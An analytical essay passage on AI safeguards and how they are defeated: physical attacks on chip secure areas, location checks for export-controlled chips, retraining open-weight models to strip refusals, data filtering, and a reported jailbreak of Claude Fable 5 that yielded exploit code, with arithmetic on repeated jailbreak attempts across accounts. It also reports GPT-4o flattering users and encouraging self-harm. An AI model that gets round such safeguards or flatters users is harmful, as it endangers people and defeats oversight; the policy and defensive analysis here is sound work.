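Nvidia removed its own restriction by mistake, but even if a company were more careful, owners could still attack the chip itself. Many processors contain a secure area, or trusted execution environment, which runs programs and stores keys out of reach of the rest of the machine. It can also perform attestation, which means using one of those keys to sign a statement about the chip and its software so that a remote computer can check that the statement is genuine.

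A person holding the processor can observe and disturb it in ways that a remote hacker usually can't. They can measure its power use, which varies slightly with the data it handles. A sudden change in voltage can make it skip a step, as Gaasedelen showed on the Xbox One. In 2020, researchers at the University of Birmingham used about $30 of equipment to tamper with the voltage of Intel processors and recover keys from programs in the secure area.

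Memory is another weak point. A secure area encrypts the data it keeps in the memory chips beside the processor. To keep large memories fast, recent designs encrypt a given value the same way each time they write it to the same place. Someone who records the traffic can't read the values but can see when one repeats. In a simplified case, if one encrypted value appears whenever a program handles a 0 in its key and another whenever it handles a 1, the pattern reveals the key.

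In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix exploited this weakness in an attack named TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted attestation keys from current Intel processors and could forge the statements those keys sign. The forgeries also undermined a protection Nvidia offers for AI work, although the researchers did not take a key from an Nvidia chip. Memory on Nvidia's main AI chips is in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to tap.

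Intel and AMD say these features are not meant to stop such physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company, which guards its own building and mainly worries about remote intruders. A check meant to catch smugglers would also have to withstand physical attacks, because the smuggler may own the building, employ the engineers and have months to work on the chip.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

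The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some there through other countries. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill of that name by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled in 2024.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way of verifying whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. A draft from July 2025, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods:

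- inspectors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips;
- an American company that keeps secure control of the chips certifies that none are missing;
- a trusted server contacts the chips and estimates how far away they are;
- the exporter uses another method that the Commerce Department accepts.

According to Legis1, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, and the act gives the department 180 days to impose the requirement. The committee's March 2026 text, however, allows a year, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. By December 9, 2026, the act was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

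### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find a smuggled chip, because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center and an owner can fake them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative that uses landmark servers, computers at known locations. In a typical design, a check would go like this:

1. A landmark server in Malaysia sends a fresh random number to a chip that is supposed to be nearby.
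2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server calculates the farthest the chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel out and back. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 37 milliseconds to reply to a signal sent from there. Ordinary network delays also slow replies, so a slow reply does not prove smuggling, but a fast one is good evidence that the key is close by.

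Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that an owner could route pings through other computers. This gets past a system that relies on internet addresses, as it did for Netflix viewers, but not a well-designed delay test, because a detour only makes the reply take longer.

A better attack is to extract the chip's key, put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. The cheap computer would then answer every ping on time. If each chip has its own key, smugglers have to repeat the extraction for each one, which protects against a class break like DeCSS. But if extraction cost $1,000, it would add less than 3 percent to the cost of a $36,000 chip. A flaw in the software that signs the replies would be worse, since smugglers could use it on thousands of chips at once.

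Smugglers could also disconnect a chip so that it missed its pings. The chip would keep working, because a location check cannot disable it. An investigator would learn only that a chip last located in Malaysia had stopped responding. For this reason, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommend combining pings with physical inspections. Their September 2026 paper, *Tracking AI Chips*, concludes that pings would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that the method has serious shortcomings.

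### Nvidia's appeal to Clipper

Nvidia objected to built-in controls in August 2025, a few days after China's internet regulator summoned it over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Governments and companies worked together to remove the danger when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, but in Nvidia's view a law requiring a kill switch would make companies add a flaw.

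Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but let the government recover the keys. The company said that Clipper had created central weaknesses for enemies to exploit, that researchers had found fundamental flaws in it, and that its government backdoor had undermined users' confidence. Nvidia said a hardware kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It rejected the comparison with "find my phone" because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

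Clipper supports the warnings about a central store of keys and the loss of customers' trust. It gives less support to the warning about flaws, because the flaw Blaze found did not help outsiders listen in. Nvidia's claim that such controls are "always a bad idea" is also hard to reconcile with its own mining limiter, which it had built into cards against the wishes of some owners.

Nvidia had money at stake too. It earns revenue from a chip wherever the chip ends up, and it could lose foreign customers if they suspect its products contain American controls. In 2025 it led lobbying that kept another export bill out of the annual defense act. That May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as *The question Nvidia was built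 not to ask* (2026) recounts.

Nvidia's position on tracking has also changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said the company's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing.

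On November 30 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. This weakens the industry's claim that nobody knows whether location checks can work, though it doesn't make Nvidia's warning about kill switches wrong.

### The reply from the bill's supporters

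CAIS Action Fund answers that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The act may still allow such mechanisms, and the clause does not mention backdoors. The clause does counter the charge that the act would force Nvidia to install a kill switch.

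The group says location checks differ from Clipper in three ways. The checks need only a software update, whereas Clipper needed a special chip. They can't read the data a chip is processing. And companies would run them openly, reporting to the government when they had credible evidence of diversion, whereas the NSA designed Clipper around a secret cipher.

The second reason is the most important. A thief who stole Clipper's keys could have listened to private calls, whereas one who broke into a location system would learn roughly where chips were. A list of a country's AI data centers would interest a foreign military, but it would reveal much less than the contents of everyone's calls.

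CAIS Action Fund says chip owners would control the verification software, but that would include smugglers, and the more control owners have, the more easily they can interfere with the check. Leaving the checks to companies that profit from sales creates a similar problem, and CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers instead.

Clipper's commercial failure is a better warning for AI chips than its technical flaw, because foreign buyers may also prefer a supplier that doesn't report where its products are. But they have fewer alternatives than Clipper's customers did, since Nvidia's chips are hard to replace and the act would apply to every covered chip exported from the United States. That makes the proposal more like the DVD license, which almost every manufacturer had to accept.

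### Designs that could stop a chip

Nvidia's fear of a kill switch had some basis. Foster had earlier planned a bill that would have stopped chips from starting up without a proper license, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also discusses finding chips in forbidden countries and deactivating them.

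The paper grew out of a workshop in August 2024 and covers several designs. One would let a developer prove how much computing it had used to train a model without revealing the model. Another would encrypt the fast connections between chips and could limit how many chips work together. Training a leading model requires many chips exchanging data quickly, so limiting connections could prevent it without affecting smaller jobs. The limit would be less useful if developers learned to train such models over slower connections.

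The most far-reaching proposal is offline licensing, in which an authority would sign a license that let a particular chip do a certain amount of work, and the chip would stop when the license ran out. The chip would need a counter that its owner can't turn back. Replacement firmware defeated a simple counter of this kind in DVD drives.

| | Clipper's key escrow | Location check | Offline licensing |
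|---|---|---|---|
| Power it gives an authority | Reading the contents of calls | Learning roughly where a chip is | Stopping a chip by refusing a new license |
| What a thief could gain from the central system | Private conversations | A list of chip locations | The ability to license any chip |
| What an owner gains by defeating it | Calls the police can't decrypt | A smuggled chip that seems to be in place | Unlimited use of the chip |

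Nvidia's comparison with Clipper fits licensing much better than location checks. Whoever held the signing key for licenses could shut down computers in other countries, and anyone who stole it could unlock every chip that relied on it. But licensing would work in places that inspectors can't reach, which is why it appeals to people who worry about very dangerous uses of AI.

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware would still have to resist physical attacks by well-funded opponents, possibly including governments, and they call for more research on tamper resistance. It would also have to protect developers' secrets, work with many kinds of chips and networks, and not cost too much. New hardware takes years to design and sell, and adding a mechanism to later chips would not change those already in use.

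### What inspectors can do

A film studio could not inspect five million DVD players in person, but AI chips are far fewer and more concentrated. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them, which requires buildings so large that they are hard to hide.

Inspectors also don't have to count everything. Suppose a customer in Malaysia bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 to China. An inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 90 percent chance of being there, so the chance that the inspector finds all 50 is:

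0.9^50 = about 0.5 percent

The owner would almost certainly be caught, even without a secret key inside the chip. This works only if the inspector chooses the chips, checks that their serial numbers are genuine and gives little warning. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but does not say that they must be unannounced. An owner who knows the date may be able to bring chips back for the day or move other evidence.

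An inspection can show that chips have left an approved building, but American inspectors can't recover them from a data center in China. Inspections and pings also can't show who is using a chip that is still in the right place. A Chinese company can, for example, rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department has separate rules for remote access, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was applying them worldwide.

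## Safeguards on AI models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the whole model, much as the owner of a DVD has the disc, the player and the key inside the player. The user can run the model without contacting its developer, alter it, and share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to alter it themselves. Safeguards on open-weight models therefore resemble copy protection more closely than any other restriction on AI does.

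Developers of open-weight models are worse off than film studios in one respect, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working whatever the developer does. The owners of Blu-ray's encryption could at least cancel a leaked key for future discs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

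### Refusals, filters and missing knowledge

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can also include a filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers, and can leave dangerous material out of the model's training text. Anyone who downloads the model can undo the refusal training with further training and can delete the filter.

Filters on open-weight models still have some value. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that they help prevent accidental harm, hinder unskilled users and give other companies something to build into their products. Region codes likewise stopped viewers who never looked for a way around them. But unskilled users don't have to remove safeguards themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have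 published thousands of text models retrained to disable safeguards.

CSS locked a film that was on the disc, so anyone with a key could watch it. If developers leave a subject out of a model's training text, the model has no knowledge of that subject to unlock. This is more like cutting a scene from a film before it goes on the disc, except that a user who finds the missing text elsewhere can train the model on it.

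| | Encrypted DVD | Model trained to refuse | Model with filtered training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner has | The whole film, locked | The dangerous ability, and training that withholds it | A model without some of the knowledge |
| What circumvention takes | A key | Further training | The missing text and much more training |
| What others can then download | The film, or a program that decrypts it | The altered model | The altered model |

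How much protection filtering gives depends on how much text and computing a user needs to put the knowledge back.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) measured this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. To avoid handling dangerous information, they used a public multiple-choice test on harmless biology that experts had chosen as a stand-in.

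The filter had two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 percent of the total.
2. A small language model read the rest and estimated whether each one covered the unwanted subject. Advice to cover your cough could stay, while a description of how to create a pathogen could not.

Running both steps took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. For one set of models, the filtering skipped the second step and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the main training text. For another set, the filtering used the second step on the text for the last stage of training, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5 percent.

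When the test did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as unfiltered models on general tests outside biology, but they may be less useful to biologists because the filter also removed many harmless documents.

The team then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Their scores rose but stayed well below those of an unfiltered model. Users could undo earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when an unwanted subject comes up, soon stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models, so a company that adapts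 one for an innocent purpose is unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

Three hundred million tokens is still a small amount of training:

550 billion ÷ 300 million = about 1,800

An attacker who went that far would have used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. The text collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous text would probably require rarer expertise.

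### What filtering left in place

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a research abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models answered most of them correctly. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up what it had never learned. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail this test too, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and supplied text.

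When the researchers wrote the paper in 2025, they thought this weakness gave an attacker little, since anyone who can find a document can read it without a model. Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, had changed his mind by autumn 2026. He knows how to code but says he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock (O'Brien, 2026). He now calls filtering alone insufficient and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". His revised view is convincing because people increasingly use models to do work, not just to look up facts.

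A reader of O'Brien's earlier summary also objected that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and physics, and that preventing this would mean removing those subjects or weakening the model's reasoning. The experiments can't show whether this is right, because they used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are far smaller and less capable than the leading ones.

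Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. When other researchers trained models without toxic text, the models were not consistently harder to retrain to behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise scientific facts appear in few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. Results for knowledge are also mixed, and one attempt at filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues find such results hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

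### Attempts to make relearning slower

Some newer methods try to keep more of the useful text. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents wastes good material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead.

Other researchers try to make a subject left out of the training text harder to learn later. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts text better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but interrupted this with adjustments in the opposite direction, which made the models worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text a model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. A one-billion-parameter model trained with these interruptions needed more than 20 times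 as much as one trained only on filtered text. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text the researchers wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

Multiplying the Deep Ignorance result by 20 would not give a reliable estimate, because the two studies used different model sizes and measures, and medicine is a much broader subject than biological weapons. But the 20-fold result does show that developers can go beyond filtering during training.

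Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already depend on filtering training data. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the training data for the open version of ESM3 excluded many viral proteins. Researchers have improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by training it on the excluded viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says that nobody knows how much of the lost ability they restored, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The paper set out to measure how much effort such recovery takes in smaller models.

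### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking test

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. Its previous model, Kimi K3, attempted cyberattacks in government tests despite its safeguards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. For the new model, Moonshot removed security-related text and exercises but kept general programming tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison.

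Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
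| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the version without cuts had gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released model kept 47.7 of those points, or 83 percent.

This is weak evidence against filtering from the start, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company built the model on K3's existing base, which had already learned from K3's original training text. Hacking is also hard to separate from programming, because a model that can find and repair a flaw has much of what it needs to exploit one. Moonshot's figures describe the model before anyone retrained it, so they don't show how long even the 9.5-point reduction would last.

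Moonshot's modest aim was that open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software that few people review. A later test supports the first claim. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

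Moonshot reported, though, that its cuts left K3.1 Pro scoring below DeepSeek's open model on that test. An attacker who wanted the highest-scoring model could download DeepSeek's, so one developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor offers the same ability.

### One person's retraining can serve everyone

With enough data and training, people can undo the safeguards on any open-weight model, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make this burdensome. That was enough to protect some products in the past. The Xbox One attack, for example, spread slowly because each owner had to repeat it on a physical console. But a person who retrains a model can publish the result, and nobody else has to repeat the work, just as in the darknet argument about films.

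Suppose restoring a missing ability to a model costs $200,000 and 10,000 people want it. If they split the cost, each pays $20. If a better training method raised the cost to $4 million, each would still pay only $400. In practice, one person or group would have to pay up front, so the safeguard holds if nobody who can afford the work is willing to do it and publish the model.

The number of people who want to undo a safeguard therefore matters. Millions of people wanted to copy films, and many want a model that doesn't refuse their requests, which explains the thousands of altered versions. Far fewer want to restore knowledge about biological weapons, and someone planning an attack has good reason not to publish the result. More people want hacking ability, including security professionals with lawful uses for it. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for hacking, because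 the knowledge is easier to separate and fewer people would work to put it back. It would offer less protection against a government or a wealthy group that could do the work in secret.

### Unix, encryption and copied music

Alec Muffett thinks that history counts against trying to control AI models at all. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* responds to a report that urged AI companies to guard their most capable models against theft. He compares guarding models with past attempts to control the Unix source code, encryption, and the copying of music and films.

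AT&T owned Unix and gave universities the source code under strict legal terms. People largely ignored the terms and shared copies. By about 1995 Linux had become a credible free replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out. Muffett concludes that companies should compete by sharing their work widely and improving it faster than their rivals.

By Muffett's dates, the restrictions on Unix lasted about 20 years. Leaked copies weakened them, but they mattered until a free substitute appeared. Substitutes for AI models arrive much sooner. On hacking tests, leading open models in July 2026 matched closed models that were only four to seven months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Muffett is therefore right that a company can't keep an ability scarce for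 long by guarding its own model.

The comparison with music fits well once a developer publishes a model, but it is weaker for a model kept private. Record companies sold millions of unencrypted CDs, while a private model may exist on only a few guarded computers. Biddle and colleagues left closely held secrets out of their darknet argument for this reason.

Muffett's advice to share widely is also based on products that did little harm to people who didn't use them. A copied song costs a record company a sale at most, and encryption mainly protects the people using it. A model that can attack computer networks may harm people who never chose to run it, so failing to keep it secret is not by itself a reason to publish it.

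### Where people go when a model is unavailable

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models can make people less safe if they have no supervised alternative. Most countries can't train advanced models. Research that Gomes cites found public cloud centers with the necessary processors in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, downloading a model may be the only practical way to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign company. If governments block downloads, Gomes expects some users to turn to informal channels and less regulated providers, where nobody can monitor them.

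Linux users had no licensed DVD player, so people with a lawful use for their discs had a reason to break CSS, the encryption on DVDs. Region codes helped keep films out of some countries for months, and pirates supplied them in the meantime. Under the export rule on encryption, by contrast, most people kept using the weak version that came with their browser even though PGP was free. Restrictions on open models would probably also stop many users and divert the determined ones, who could include a hospital that must keep its records in the country as well as a criminal.

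Gomes adds that customers can also remove safeguards from models that run on a provider's servers if the provider lets them retrain their own versions. This is a weakness, but the provider can inspect the training material and shut down the altered version, whereas nobody can shut down a downloaded copy.

Gomes would rather make openness safer by building checks into chips and setting rules for testing and legal liability. The chips could, for example, record training runs or limit unapproved work. Such checks would face the same physical attacks as other secure areas in processors. They would also miss the smaller models that people run at home, unless ordinary computers had the checks too.

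### Safeguards that governments might accept

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, predicts in *Locked Down* that governments will not tolerate powerful models whose safeguards users can train away. He points to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that users access remotely. American officials accepted its release only after long negotiations over the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and such classifiers cannot protect a model on a user's own computer. Leicht expects officials to start with indirect pressure on open models, such as stricter purchasing rules and warnings to the companies that host them. He worries that this will concentrate power in intelligence agencies.

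Governments have accepted things they once called intolerable. American officials spent the 1990s trying to stop the spread of encryption they could not read, and gave up by the end of the decade. Leicht replies that encryption was too easy to spread for any government to control, whereas AI depends on large data centers and huge investments. This is a good reason to expect more control over new models, since few companies can train them. Those companies have known addresses and assets, as did the manufacturers that had to accept the DVD license, so rules are easier to enforce against them. The argument is weaker for models already published, which people can copy as easily as they copied PGP.

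Many of the leading open models come from China, which limits what American officials can do directly. But in October 2026 China itself proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws, Baptista reported. Leicht's prediction may therefore hold in more than one country.

Leicht advises supporters of open models to fund research into removing dangerous abilities in a way that users can't easily reverse. Nobody has yet shown this in a leading model. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, including how to filter text in many languages and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text. They also call for better tests of what a model can do after someone has altered it.

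AISI counts such tests among the most important precautions, along with filtering. Testers with full access retrain the model as an attacker might, to show the developer the likely worst case before it decides whether to publish. A failed attempt proves little about what a more persistent attacker could do, as Anderson warned about tests of copy protection, but a successful one can still lead the developer to cancel a release that nobody could reverse.

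Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it first as a service and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November. AISI's results on the three simulated networks came out on December 8, when people could already download the model.

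## Safeguards on AI models that run on the provider's computers

The owner of a DVD player could experiment on it in private for months. When a model runs only on its provider's computers, anyone trying to get past its safeguards has to send every attempt to the company trying to stop them.

The provider can therefore study those attempts, change the check for every customer at once and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

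A jailbreak can still be a class break, as DeCSS was. The provider can block a jailbreak it knows about, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. How much that matters depends on the misuse. A few answers may be enough for someone seeking dangerous information, but someone who wants the model to break into a company's network needs it to keep working through many steps, which gives the provider more chances to notice.

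### The layers on Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the safeguards described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that protect important software.

Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also added safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to collect answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. In early use, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

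Hacking is hard to classify because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts such requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing software that locks a victim's files for ransom | Block |
| High risk, with lawful uses | Breaking into a network to test its defenses | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
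| Low risk, but open to misuse | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Harmless | Debugging a program | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Whether a request in the high-risk group is part of a crime or legitimate work depends on who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed. A classifier usually can't verify either from the request. CSS had a similar weakness, since it blocked film professors preparing lectures as well as pirates.

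Classifiers also miss some harmful requests, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In an invented example, 100 of every million requests are harmful. A loose setting catches 90 percent of these and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. A strict setting catches 99 percent of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 4 percent of the harmless ones.

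| Setting | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 | about 5,000 |
| Strict | 1 | about 40,000 |

The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 35,000 more harmless ones. Passing blocked requests to another model makes this tradeoff easier to accept, because most of the harmless ones still get an answer.

The margin also makes a weak jailbreak less useful, because someone who barely gets past the classifiers gets answers only to requests that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Getting seriously harmful help takes a stronger jailbreak.

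The last layer works after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests, each of which may seem innocent. The company says that it doesn't train models on this data, that it logs every time an employee looks at it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

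Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that business customers objected to the 30-day rule. They had reason to, because a store of recent conversations is worth stealing, as Clipper's store of keys would have been. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around the start of September, it offered businesses a new system. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the company, this system can protect privacy as well as keeping no data would, while still letting Anthropic police misuse.

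### The order of June 12

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

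The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Netscape had screened downloads of the strong-encryption version of its browser in the 1990s, but Anthropic had no time to build a similar system.

This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

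The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards, after which the model identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, accept that the worry was reasonable. If the safeguards on such a model failed, a hostile user could gain a real advantage against fragile financial systems and infrastructure.

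The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other explanations that people had offered. One was that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version without White House permission. The other was Anthropic's existing quarrel with the administration over military uses of its models. Froman doubts that the public will ever know which mattered most.

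Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would, if made a general rule, stop every leading company from releasing new models. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

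Later tests by Anthropic supported its main technical point. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic chose the tests and had a strong interest in the result, but a competitor or a government laboratory could easily check the claim because most of the models were sold to the public.

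The tests show what the jailbreak had given anyone, but they don't fully show what else it might have given them, because a method that gets past a classifier once may work on other requests. Officials who had only just seen the report could reasonably have wanted time to find out. But an order based on nationality was a poor way to address that worry, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to tell which customers were American, the order would have left them with access.

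### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the company says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But it also wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

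A 99 percent success rate would be poor protection for a device in someone's home, because the owner can keep trying, as Gaasedelen did with the Xbox One. Suppose a jailbreak of a served model gets through 1 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 = about 63 percent

But if the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. An attacker could open 20 accounts to get the 100 attempts back, so the protection also depends on how hard it is to open new accounts unnoticed.

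Once Anthropic installed its classifier, the change covered every user of Fable 5. No restriction on discs or players could be repaired so quickly. Even on Blu-ray, cancelling a leaked key took weeks and protected only new discs. Anthropic's central control over the model had also let a government shut it down worldwide with one letter.

### Four criteria for a jailbreak

Part of the dispute in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from 0 for a finding of no practical importance to 4 for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

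- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of use:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the method.

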